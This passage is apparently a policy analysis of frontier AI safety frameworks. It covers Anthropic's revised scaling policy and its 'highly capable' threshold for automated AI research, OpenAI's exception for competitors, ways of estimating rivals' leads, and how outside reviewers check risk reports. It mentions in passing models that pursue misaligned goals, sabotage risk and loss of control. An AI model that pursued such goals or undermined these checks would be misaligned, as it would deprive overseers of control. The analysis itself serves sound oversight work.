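Both duties to delay depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic applies to a model if it concludes that the model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is the ability to replace Anthropic's whole research staff at up to five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

For that, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect. The rate must also be twice the fastest the company has seen over at least three generations of models developed without significant help from AI. Finally, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

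Doubling the rate of AI progress squares the improvement made in a year, because progress compounds. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, the improvement would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive might not achieve this, since doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

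Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. This could mean doubling progress in capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. The July revision addressed what to conclude if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but overall progress was steady or slowing.

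As an invented example, suppose a chip shortage would cut yearly progress from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise have been, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9), yet progress is no faster than before the shortage. Under version 3.4, this would not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that other factors might continue to offset the acceleration from AI, so the earlier trend would continue. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, but admits that this has proven difficult to define in practice.

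This definition is reasonable if the concern is runaway progress, but a rival condition that uses it leaves a lot out. In the example, AI might be doing most of the research at several companies without any of them having a highly capable model by this definition. A model that only helped people make weapons would not qualify either, however dangerous it was. Anthropic has other plans for such a model, but it has not promised to delay it if Anthropic is ahead of its competitors or if they have better safeguards.

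The term may start to matter fairly soon. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic says it is plausible that as early as the beginning of 2027 its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy, and the objections

Anthropic justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, since the total risk from AI depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

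Karnofsky defended the change in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he emphasised how much effort Anthropic had needed to develop the ASL-3 protections, and claimed that some higher standards, such as RAND Security Level 5, are not currently possible. He also thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely. If he is right on both points, a company that promised on its own to meet such a standard could keep that promise only by stopping development, perhaps for a long time, with no assurance that others would stop too.

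Another argument for the rewrite is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. An announcement on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, shows how this might have worked. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold based on automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to make an affirmative case that it had mitigated the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. The company acknowledged that ruling this threshold out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

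Version 3.0 then dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. A supporter of the rewrite could say that Anthropic was already disclosing the risk voluntarily, and that a policy should make such honesty easy. A critic could answer that Anthropic removed a threshold just as its models were getting close to it. The timing is consistent with both views. Anthropic still has an incentive not to call a model highly capable, because doing so could oblige it to delay the model, at least when the company is ahead.

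The most damaging objection is that Anthropic withdrew a seemingly firm promise. It had described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections, and many people took this to mean it would pause if it had to. Karnofsky called the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in version 3.0, and others argue that the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. They find it understandable that some people now trust its new commitments less.

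Anthropic can correctly reply that the footnote was always there, but it didn't invoke the footnote. In July it still said that the situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue "has not yet arisen", though it considered this likely enough to prepare for. It withdrew the promise before that situation arose, based on a prediction about its competitors. This is more honest than leaving in place a promise it expected to break, but it also means that nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept it.

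Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite but later came to see it more positively. They consider three options that Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and disclose more, as it did. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. They also value the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and note that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

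The comparison is a little too favourable to the new policy, because Anthropic still has the same interest in concluding that its marginal risk is small. It can justify going ahead by arguing this in a risk report, though it now has to give more reasons and get more approvals, which should help.

Williams and Freund think that dropping its promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would not have the same effect. They give this less weight than others do, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return.

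The suggestion that Anthropic could have promised more on its own is hard to rebut. It could have committed to a minimum number of staff or level of investment for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have put it far behind its rivals, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why they are missing.

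They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need to play a more substantial role.

### A planned framework on the pace of development

On 19 October 2026 Anthropic added a goal to its roadmap to publish a policy framework for targeting the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. This could eventually reduce the need for conditions that depend on rivals. Anthropic's existing proposals to governments focus on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous systems. It now believes that governments may also need to address speed directly, because automated research could advance AI too fast for safety measures or institutions to keep up.

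The framework would offer options to policymakers but would not bind Anthropic. The company may also decide against proposing one, in which case it will publish an explanation. The date may change too. Anthropic finished an earlier goal, on testing its own safeguards, months ahead of schedule, but it postponed part of a security project from May to September 2026 to work on something it considered more urgent.

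A limit binding every developer would answer the complaint that careful companies lose ground by waiting, but countries could still make the same complaint about each other. The roadmap says Anthropic wants safety across the industry without slowing AI development in democracies relative to autocracies, so a framework governing the pace of development would have to address whether a country may relax its limits because of what a rival country does.

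### OpenAI's four requirements

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* keeps strong safeguards as the default but includes an exception with more conditions than Anthropic's 2024 footnote. The exception applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability, OpenAI's two levels of dangerous ability, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability if it meets four requirements.

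OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has occurred. It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to validate that they are.

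Because this clause requires confirmation, it is slower to take effect than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which a forecast could trigger. OpenAI can use it only after a competitor has built a dangerous model, though the competitor need not have released it. OpenAI's public summary mentioned only a developer that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework also covers development. Most attackers cannot use an unreleased model unless someone steals it, so in that case OpenAI would have trouble showing that weakening its own safeguards left the overall risk about the same.

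That assessment of overall risk is the most important of the four requirements, and it depends on the undefined word "meaningfully". The promise to stay more protective than the competitor could require very little, since almost any filter would satisfy it if the competitor had no safeguards. OpenAI included the promise to avoid a race to the bottom. It would prevent a company from adopting weaker safeguards than its competitor, but the company could still lower its own almost to the level of a careless competitor's.

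Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions about ordinary deployments. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. The four requirements don't apply to that judgment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so an outsider might notice a competitor's influence there, but OpenAI wouldn't have to announce that it had changed a standard.

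The framework directs OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical capability, the most dangerous level, until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The exception covers competitors' Critical systems and allows OpenAI to adjust "the level of safeguards". The framework does not make clear whether OpenAI could also use the exception to lift a halt.

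Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the exception as soon as it appeared. The article quoted OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements", which comes from the public summary and is immediately followed there by the four requirements for doing so. Those four address the objection that OpenAI could drop its safeguards whenever a competitor did, but not the objection that OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

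The clause was still in force in September 2026, as far as OpenAI's publications show. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, alongside a new document on legal compliance. In August, the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra had Critical cybersecurity capability and linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI could still change or remove the clause in the rewrite.

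| Clause | Fact about the rival | Certainty required | Effect on the company's duties | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | It passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A forecast is enough | May loosen them | Make the case for regulation to the US government |
| Anthropic 3.4, when it leads | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Clear evidence | Tightens them: delay until it has a strong safety argument or loses its significant lead | Company plan and risk reports |
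| Anthropic 3.4, when competitors are careful | All those with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Strong evidence about every one | Tightens them: delay until it matches their risk reduction | Company plan and risk reports |
| Anthropic 3.4, when a competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better and costs no more to adopt | Strong evidence | Tightens them: significant effort to match, with no required delay | Company plan and risk reports |
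| OpenAI, 2025 | It has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | May loosen them | No meaningful rise in overall risk, public acknowledgement, better safeguards than the rival's, and information to validate them |

### Alder under both companies' rules

Suppose Alder had adopted Anthropic's current policy before it trained its pathogen model. The model can help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, so Alder would have promised protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including robust filters, whatever Birch did. Its filters fail in an afternoon, so releasing the model would break that promise, and Birch's carelessness would not change that.

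In this case the rewrite made the policy stricter. Under the 2024 clause, Alder could have considered lowering its safeguards as soon as Birch was on track to pass the threshold imminently, perhaps months before Birch had a model. However, the current policy doesn't specify what happens if a company can't keep one of its unconditional promises. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would then pause. The appendix's duties to delay would not apply, because Alder's model isn't highly capable.

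Now suppose Alder's filters work, but its model can also replace all of its researchers at an acceptable cost. Alder needs nine months to build a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Birch is six months behind, as before. If Alder doesn't consider six months "soon", it is in the lead and has to wait until its remaining lead is no longer significant. That could be in month three, if Alder considers a three-month lead insignificant, and it will be by month six, when Birch catches up. If Alder does consider six months "soon", it never has to wait, and the appendix lets it proceed on the first day.

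Alder's obligations also depend on Birch's safeguards. If Alder had strong evidence that Birch would soon have a highly capable model and could make a strong safety argument for it, Alder would have to delay until it could match Birch. Birch has almost no safeguards, so Alder has no such obligation.

OpenAI's framework would treat the original pathogen model differently. The model would probably count as High, so Alder could not release it without adequate safeguards. In month three, Birch has not yet built its own model, so Alder must hold its model back, even if it is sure Birch will succeed. Once Birch releases its model in month six, Alder can try to confirm that Birch's model is as dangerous as expected and has poor safeguards. Alder's filters are weak but better than Birch's, and Alder can announce the change and publish its evidence.

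Alder then has to decide whether its release would meaningfully increase the overall risk. In the earlier example, the release raised the yearly chance of catastrophe from 2 percent to 2.3 percent. That increase looks small next to the danger from Birch, but it is three times the 0.1 percent that Alder's own safety condition allowed. Alder may release the model in month six if it compares the increase with Birch's risk, but must wait until month nine if it uses its own limit.

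## Measuring how close a rival is

Alder's choices have depended on knowing that Birch is six months behind, which the example assumed. A real developer has to estimate the gap from outside, often with little information. OpenAI complained in November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit (2026).

### Four things "close" can mean

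A rival might have released a system with the relevant capability, be using one internally, be training one, or be able to build one soon.

Once a rival releases a model, anyone with an account can test it, and general benchmark scores usually follow within days. Dangerous abilities take longer to measure because the public version may refuse the relevant requests. If the rival publishes the weights, testers can train the model to stop refusing and then measure those abilities.

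Outsiders usually learn about a model in internal use only when its developer chooses to mention it. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies seem to rush theirs out.

Training is also hard to detect. On 15 October 2026 Microsoft disclosed that it had trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 16,000 Nvidia chips over 38 days in August and September, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). The public heard about the run at least two weeks after it ended and seven weeks after it began, and from a company that wanted people to know. Outsiders can watch a data centre being built and estimate how much power it draws, but they can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model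 or serving customers.

Judging whether a rival could build a system soon requires a forecast. Outsiders can make one early, based on the rival's chips, staff, money and latest model, but they may get the date badly wrong.

| Fact about the rival | What outsiders can observe | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Has released the system | The model itself, through tests | Days for general ability, longer for dangerous abilities |
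| Has it internally | Company statements, leaks | Often months, or not until release |
| Is training it | Data centres, power use, company statements | Often after the run has ended |
| Could build it soon | Chips, staff, money, earlier models | Early, but only as a forecast |

Outsiders therefore know least about the period when the rival acquires the capability. If Birch has the capability in month four but tests its model internally for two months before release, Alder may not find out until month six.

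Release dates can also misstate a lead when companies hold models back for different lengths of time:

lead between models = gap between releases + leader's holding time − rival's holding time.

If American companies hold finished models for three months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for one, models released seven months apart were finished nine months apart. These holding times are hypothetical, but ChinaTalk makes the same kind of correction, adding a personal estimate of two months to a measured gap of seven. Alder would know its own holding time but would have to guess Birch's.

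### Turning test scores into months

In April 2026, Stanford University's AI Index said the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" (Business Today, 2026). Part of the evidence came from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March, the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7 percent (CIW, *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*).

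That percentage means very little, because the zero point of such a rating is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent even though the models were the same. On the usual chess-style scale, a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. This is a real but small advantage in how much people like the answers. Two models could have nearly equal Arena ratings even if only one could help someone make a pathogen.

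A combined index is more useful for estimating a lead. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the AI research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 7-point gap corresponds to roughly six months of progress.

Converting a score gap into months depends on the method, because companies release models in steps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three methods: counting from the release of the frontier model just above the laggard's score, counting from the release of the one just below it, or comparing smooth trend lines. scaling01 prefers the third. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. That is above GPT-5 and below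 Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released in November 2025 and which scored 153.5. Kimi was therefore more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5, but only five counting from Gemini. GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the best models available that April, was 6 points ahead of Kimi, which is also about five months at the usual rate of progress.

The scores are uncertain too. Kimi's confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, or about nine months of progress at the frontier. Some of this uncertainty probably shifts all the scores together, which would make comparisons between models more reliable than comparing their intervals would imply. Still, the figures aren't precise enough to tell a three-month lead from a five-month one.

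A lead can also appear within weeks. On 23 October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and just below the top score (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). By 11 November a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). At 14 points a year, Argon had gone from nearly level to about seven months behind in less than three weeks. A week later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which it says ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On evidence like this, a duty that applied only while a company had a significant lead could start and stop within weeks.

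Gaps also differ between abilities. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed closed models by an average of four months on the general index. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Mantell and Stewart. Chinese companies seem to be closest to American ones in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software on its own. ChinaTalk points out that this skill matters for automating AI research, so a rival condition based on it might apply sooner than the general index suggests. For Alder, the general index would be a poor guide to whether Birch's model could help a novice make a weapon.

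Some of these problems are smaller when one tester examines several companies' models in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does this, sometimes before the models are released. It also tests for dangerous abilities that most public benchmarks leave out. Its comparisons are therefore better than a leaderboard for judging whether a rival is close, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access. If Birch refused, the institute would have to wait for the release.

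### Estimating a lead from computing capacity

Computing capacity is easier to estimate than the ability of a secret model, because companies buy chips in large numbers from few suppliers. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the United States has 72 percent of the computing power installed worldwide since 2022 and China has about 10 percent. The gap between the leading companies is larger. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that America's top AI companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as China's, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.

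IFP used the historical relation between computing power and capability to convert this sixteenfold advantage into a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings. Older conversions give longer leads. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, treated a tenfold advantage as equivalent to a lead of one to two years, so a sixteenfold advantage would give a lead of 14 to 29 months.

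The measured gap is much smaller than any of these because followers can copy. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. IFP estimates that this recovers about six and a half of the 13 months for Chinese companies. ChinaTalk suspects that following helps more than this, since a company that waits can also buy training data more cheaply and use techniques that others have already proved. Subtracting IFP's six and a half months from the 13 gives about the gap that tests measure, but this is only limited support for the estimate because there is little evidence on how much copying helps.

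A rival's computing power is good evidence of what it could build on its own, but weaker evidence of how soon it will have a particular capability, especially if it can study a released model that already has that capability.

### Estimates at the end of 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he put the gap between American and Chinese models at "generally" six to 12 months. In Freedom Bunker's account, American companies are "rarely more than" six to 12 months ahead. The difference would matter in a rule, because the first wording describes the usual gap and the second describes something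 close to the maximum. Neither account explains how Amodei arrived at the figures. He has an interest in the subject, but he also knows more about Anthropic's unreleased models than any outsider.

| Source | Comparison | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2026 | Leading American companies with each other | Not given in press accounts | A few months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | American and Chinese models | Not given in press accounts | 6–12 months |
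| Epoch AI, models from 2023 to December 2025 | American and Chinese models | Combined index, by release date | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Closed and open-weight models | Combined index, by release date | 4 months on average |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Closed and open-weight models | Cybersecurity tests | 6–7 months |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | American and Chinese models, including unreleased ones | Epoch AI's gap plus a personal estimate | About 9 months |

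The estimates for China agree fairly well, partly because several use the same data from Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so an average over two or three years is a weak guide to its present size. For a company's rival condition, the gap of a few months between American companies may matter most, since a condition that refers to any competitor will usually depend on the nearest one, which is probably another American company.

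### Perplexity as a common measure

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that developers could apply to their models before release. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends comparing developers and setting shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. To measure perplexity, testers take a text that the model did not train on and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then calculate

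log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

where p₁ to pₙ are those probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to this number. Lower values mean better predictions.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 50, 25, 80 and 40 percent. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 0.92) / 4, or about 0.80. The perplexity is about 2.2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the same tokens 60, 30, 80 and 45 percent, its log-perplexity is about 0.68.

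Pachocki worries about improvements as small as this one. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He is extrapolating from one company's models, but his forecast explains the appeal of a measure that doesn't require guessing in advance which ability to test for. The measure could also show how capable a model is while it is still internal, when outsiders know little about it.

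Scores from different companies are hard to compare because companies use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, and the sum of the logarithms in the formula is 20 for each. If one company's method divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other's divides it into 20, the models' log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00, so the second model looks much worse. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead, which would solve the token problem. Companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

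Microsoft managed one direct comparison with a rival's model. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was possible only because Microsoft used the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Microsoft is also a shareholder in OpenAI, and few competitors could expect such help.

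Perplexity also misses much of what makes models more capable. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step before answering greatly improves a model's abilities but does not lower its perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to about 154, roughly two years of progress at the recent rate. A competitor that judged OpenAI by perplexity alone would have thought it had barely improved. Also, nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach on a given text, and near that floor a small improvement might correspond to a large gain in ability.

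Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures either, because the test set is the company's private code, though keeping it private also stops rivals from training on it. If perplexity determined when a company had to stop, the company would have a reason to choose a text on which its model looked weak. Alder could use Birch's published score as one piece of evidence, provided someone independent had run the test.

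### What a warning is worth

Suppose "close" means within six months of Alder's capability, and Alder initially thinks a given rival has a 20 percent chance of being close. Alder watches for a warning sign, such as an unusual purchase of chips. The sign appears in 80 percent of cases where a rival is close and in 15 percent of cases where it isn't. These figures are invented.

In 100 such cases, the rival is close in 20, and Alder sees a warning in 16 of them. The rival is not close in the other 80, but Alder sees a false warning in 12. Of the 28 warnings, 16 are correct, so a warning raises the chance that the rival is close from 20 percent to about 57 percent. That would justify looking harder, but it would not be the rigorous confirmation that OpenAI's clause requires. A second, independent warning of equal quality would raise the chance to about 88 percent, but two newspaper stories that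 repeat the same rumour would count as one warning.

The absence of a warning is more informative. Alder sees none in 72 of the 100 cases, and the rival is not close in 68 of those, so Alder can be about 94 percent confident that this rival is not close.

But Anthropic's duty to delay when it leads applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. If Alder has five independent rivals and sees no warning about any of them, its confidence that none is close is 0.944 to the fifth power, or about 75 percent, which leaves a one in four chance that at least one is close.

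Rivals are not really independent, since they copy one another and hire one another's staff. If Alder is 94 percent confident about each of five rivals separately, its confidence about all five together must lie between about 72 and 94 percent, however they influence one another. To reach 95 percent for five independent rivals, Alder would need about 99 percent for each. Its warning sign would then have to appear in more than 96 percent of the cases where a rival was close, without producing more false alarms.

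False alarms are a separate problem. Even if all five rivals are far behind, Alder has a 56 percent chance of seeing at least one false warning (1 − 0.85^5), which it could use to say that the evidence of its lead was not clear. A careful company might investigate the warning and dismiss it, but a company that would rather not wait has no reason to investigate.

The starting estimate also matters a great deal.

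| Initial chance that each rival is close | Chance that a rival is close after one warning | Confidence that one rival is not close, with no warning | Confidence that none of five is close, with no warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 99% | 94% |
| 20% | 57% | 94% | 75% |
| 50% | 84% | 81% | 35% |

If leading American companies are only a few months apart, a starting estimate of 20 percent is too low for the nearest rivals when "soon" means about six months. A leading company would rarely have clear evidence that it was alone. The clause could apply more often if "soon" meant one month, but the company would then have to wait only when its lead was already obvious, and others would still disagree about what "clear" meant.

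### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies faced a similar problem in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American analysts had to estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, but spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so they relied heavily on what Soviet industry could produce. In 1958 the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles about a year after deploying the first ones, and 500 a year or two later.

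These were forecasts of what the Soviet Union could build, but many people came to treat them as facts about what it was building. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about mass-producing missiles. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, argued for higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy did. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

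In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a similar confusion about Chinese AI in 2026. Many people in Washington believe that China is catching up even though tests consistently show its models behind, and Qian argues that they mistake resources and ambitions for capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into AI. When Qian asked people in Washington how large an American lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

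Satellite photographs did most to correct the belief in a missile gap. Spy planes had found little sign of the expected missiles, but they had missed too much territory to settle the matter, and flights over the Soviet Union ended after it shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first film recovered from an American Corona satellite covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier flights combined. By September 1961, US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was ahead, and the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said so publicly in October. By then, President Kennedy had already accelerated the American missile programme.

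Intelligence agencies can also underestimate how close a rival is. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the test took place in August 1949. A rule requiring developers always to discount warnings about rivals would have failed in that case.

Analysts in 1961 could count launchers because they were large and were kept outdoors. A photograph of a data centre would not show what Birch's newest model can do. To find out, Alder needs test results from inside Birch, checked by someone Alder trusts.

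## Who confirms that a condition has been met

Someone also has to check Alder's claims about itself. Ideally this judge would know everything Alder knows, gain nothing from the answer, and have the power to stop a release. In practice, executives know the most and have the most to gain from going ahead. Outsiders have less to gain, but they usually see less, and so far most can only publish their objections.

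### Executives and boards

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and which development or deployment plans may go ahead. They do this after experts inside the company have drafted a risk report and colleagues have criticised it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

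Both executives can see whatever the company knows about its models, but they also have strong reasons to approve. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Delaying a model at such a time could be especially expensive.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes a bad decision harder to hide. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and if a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Employees who think the report is wrong can object, but they cannot delay the release.

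The board and the trust must both approve the report when marginal risk plays a "major" role in the decision. The extra reporting on competitors, benefits and advocacy for regulation is required even if marginal risk is only part of the justification. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision the board might overturn, makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, and may therefore decide whether the role is major enough for the board to vote.

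Directors also get most of their information from the company. If Alder's directors doubted a claim that Birch was close, they would probably have to rely on the estimates Alder's staff had chosen to show them.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or their appointee decides. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, a board committee oversees these decisions and the board can reverse them. The company's separate framework for legal compliance requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. OpenAI may ask outside experts for their views but doesn't have to.

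The senior reviewers who can veto a training run under OpenAI's newer guidelines all work for the company. OpenAI must meet four requirements before it adjusts its safeguards because of a competitor, and board approval is not one of them. Anthropic's rule is stricter about board approval, at least when a competitor is a major factor in the decision.

### Outside reviewers

Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each determine that a report is that heavily redacted. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it is. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review of any risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

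Anthropic requires a reviewer to understand how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and anyone above them must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, romantic partner or housemate of anyone at the company. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them, which could still admit a firm that earns most of its income from AI companies.

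Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the trust do, with redactions only where the law or the company's legal rights require them. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can criticise the report and the company's conduct, provided they don't disclose confidential information. The company hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board sees the report, but the policy doesn't yet require this. It also doesn't yet require Anthropic to wait for the reviewers before it acts.

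METR has done several such reviews. Its evidence for the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is enough to test an argument, but a reviewer who relies on such evidence may never learn about a document the company doesn't mention.

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models, so it still depends on their goodwill. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledged that the need for good relationships had affected its work. It had been fairly reluctant to contest redactions, and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly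 relevant. It still stood by its conclusions. A reviewer that charged companies fees would have a further reason to avoid offending them.

After the February rewrite, Williams and Freund complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" because outside review was required only under narrow conditions. They suggested that the company could help create suitable reviewers by committing to work with them.

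### A disputed threshold

In November 2026, METR's staff and Anthropic had to consider whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. METR had spent months examining how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

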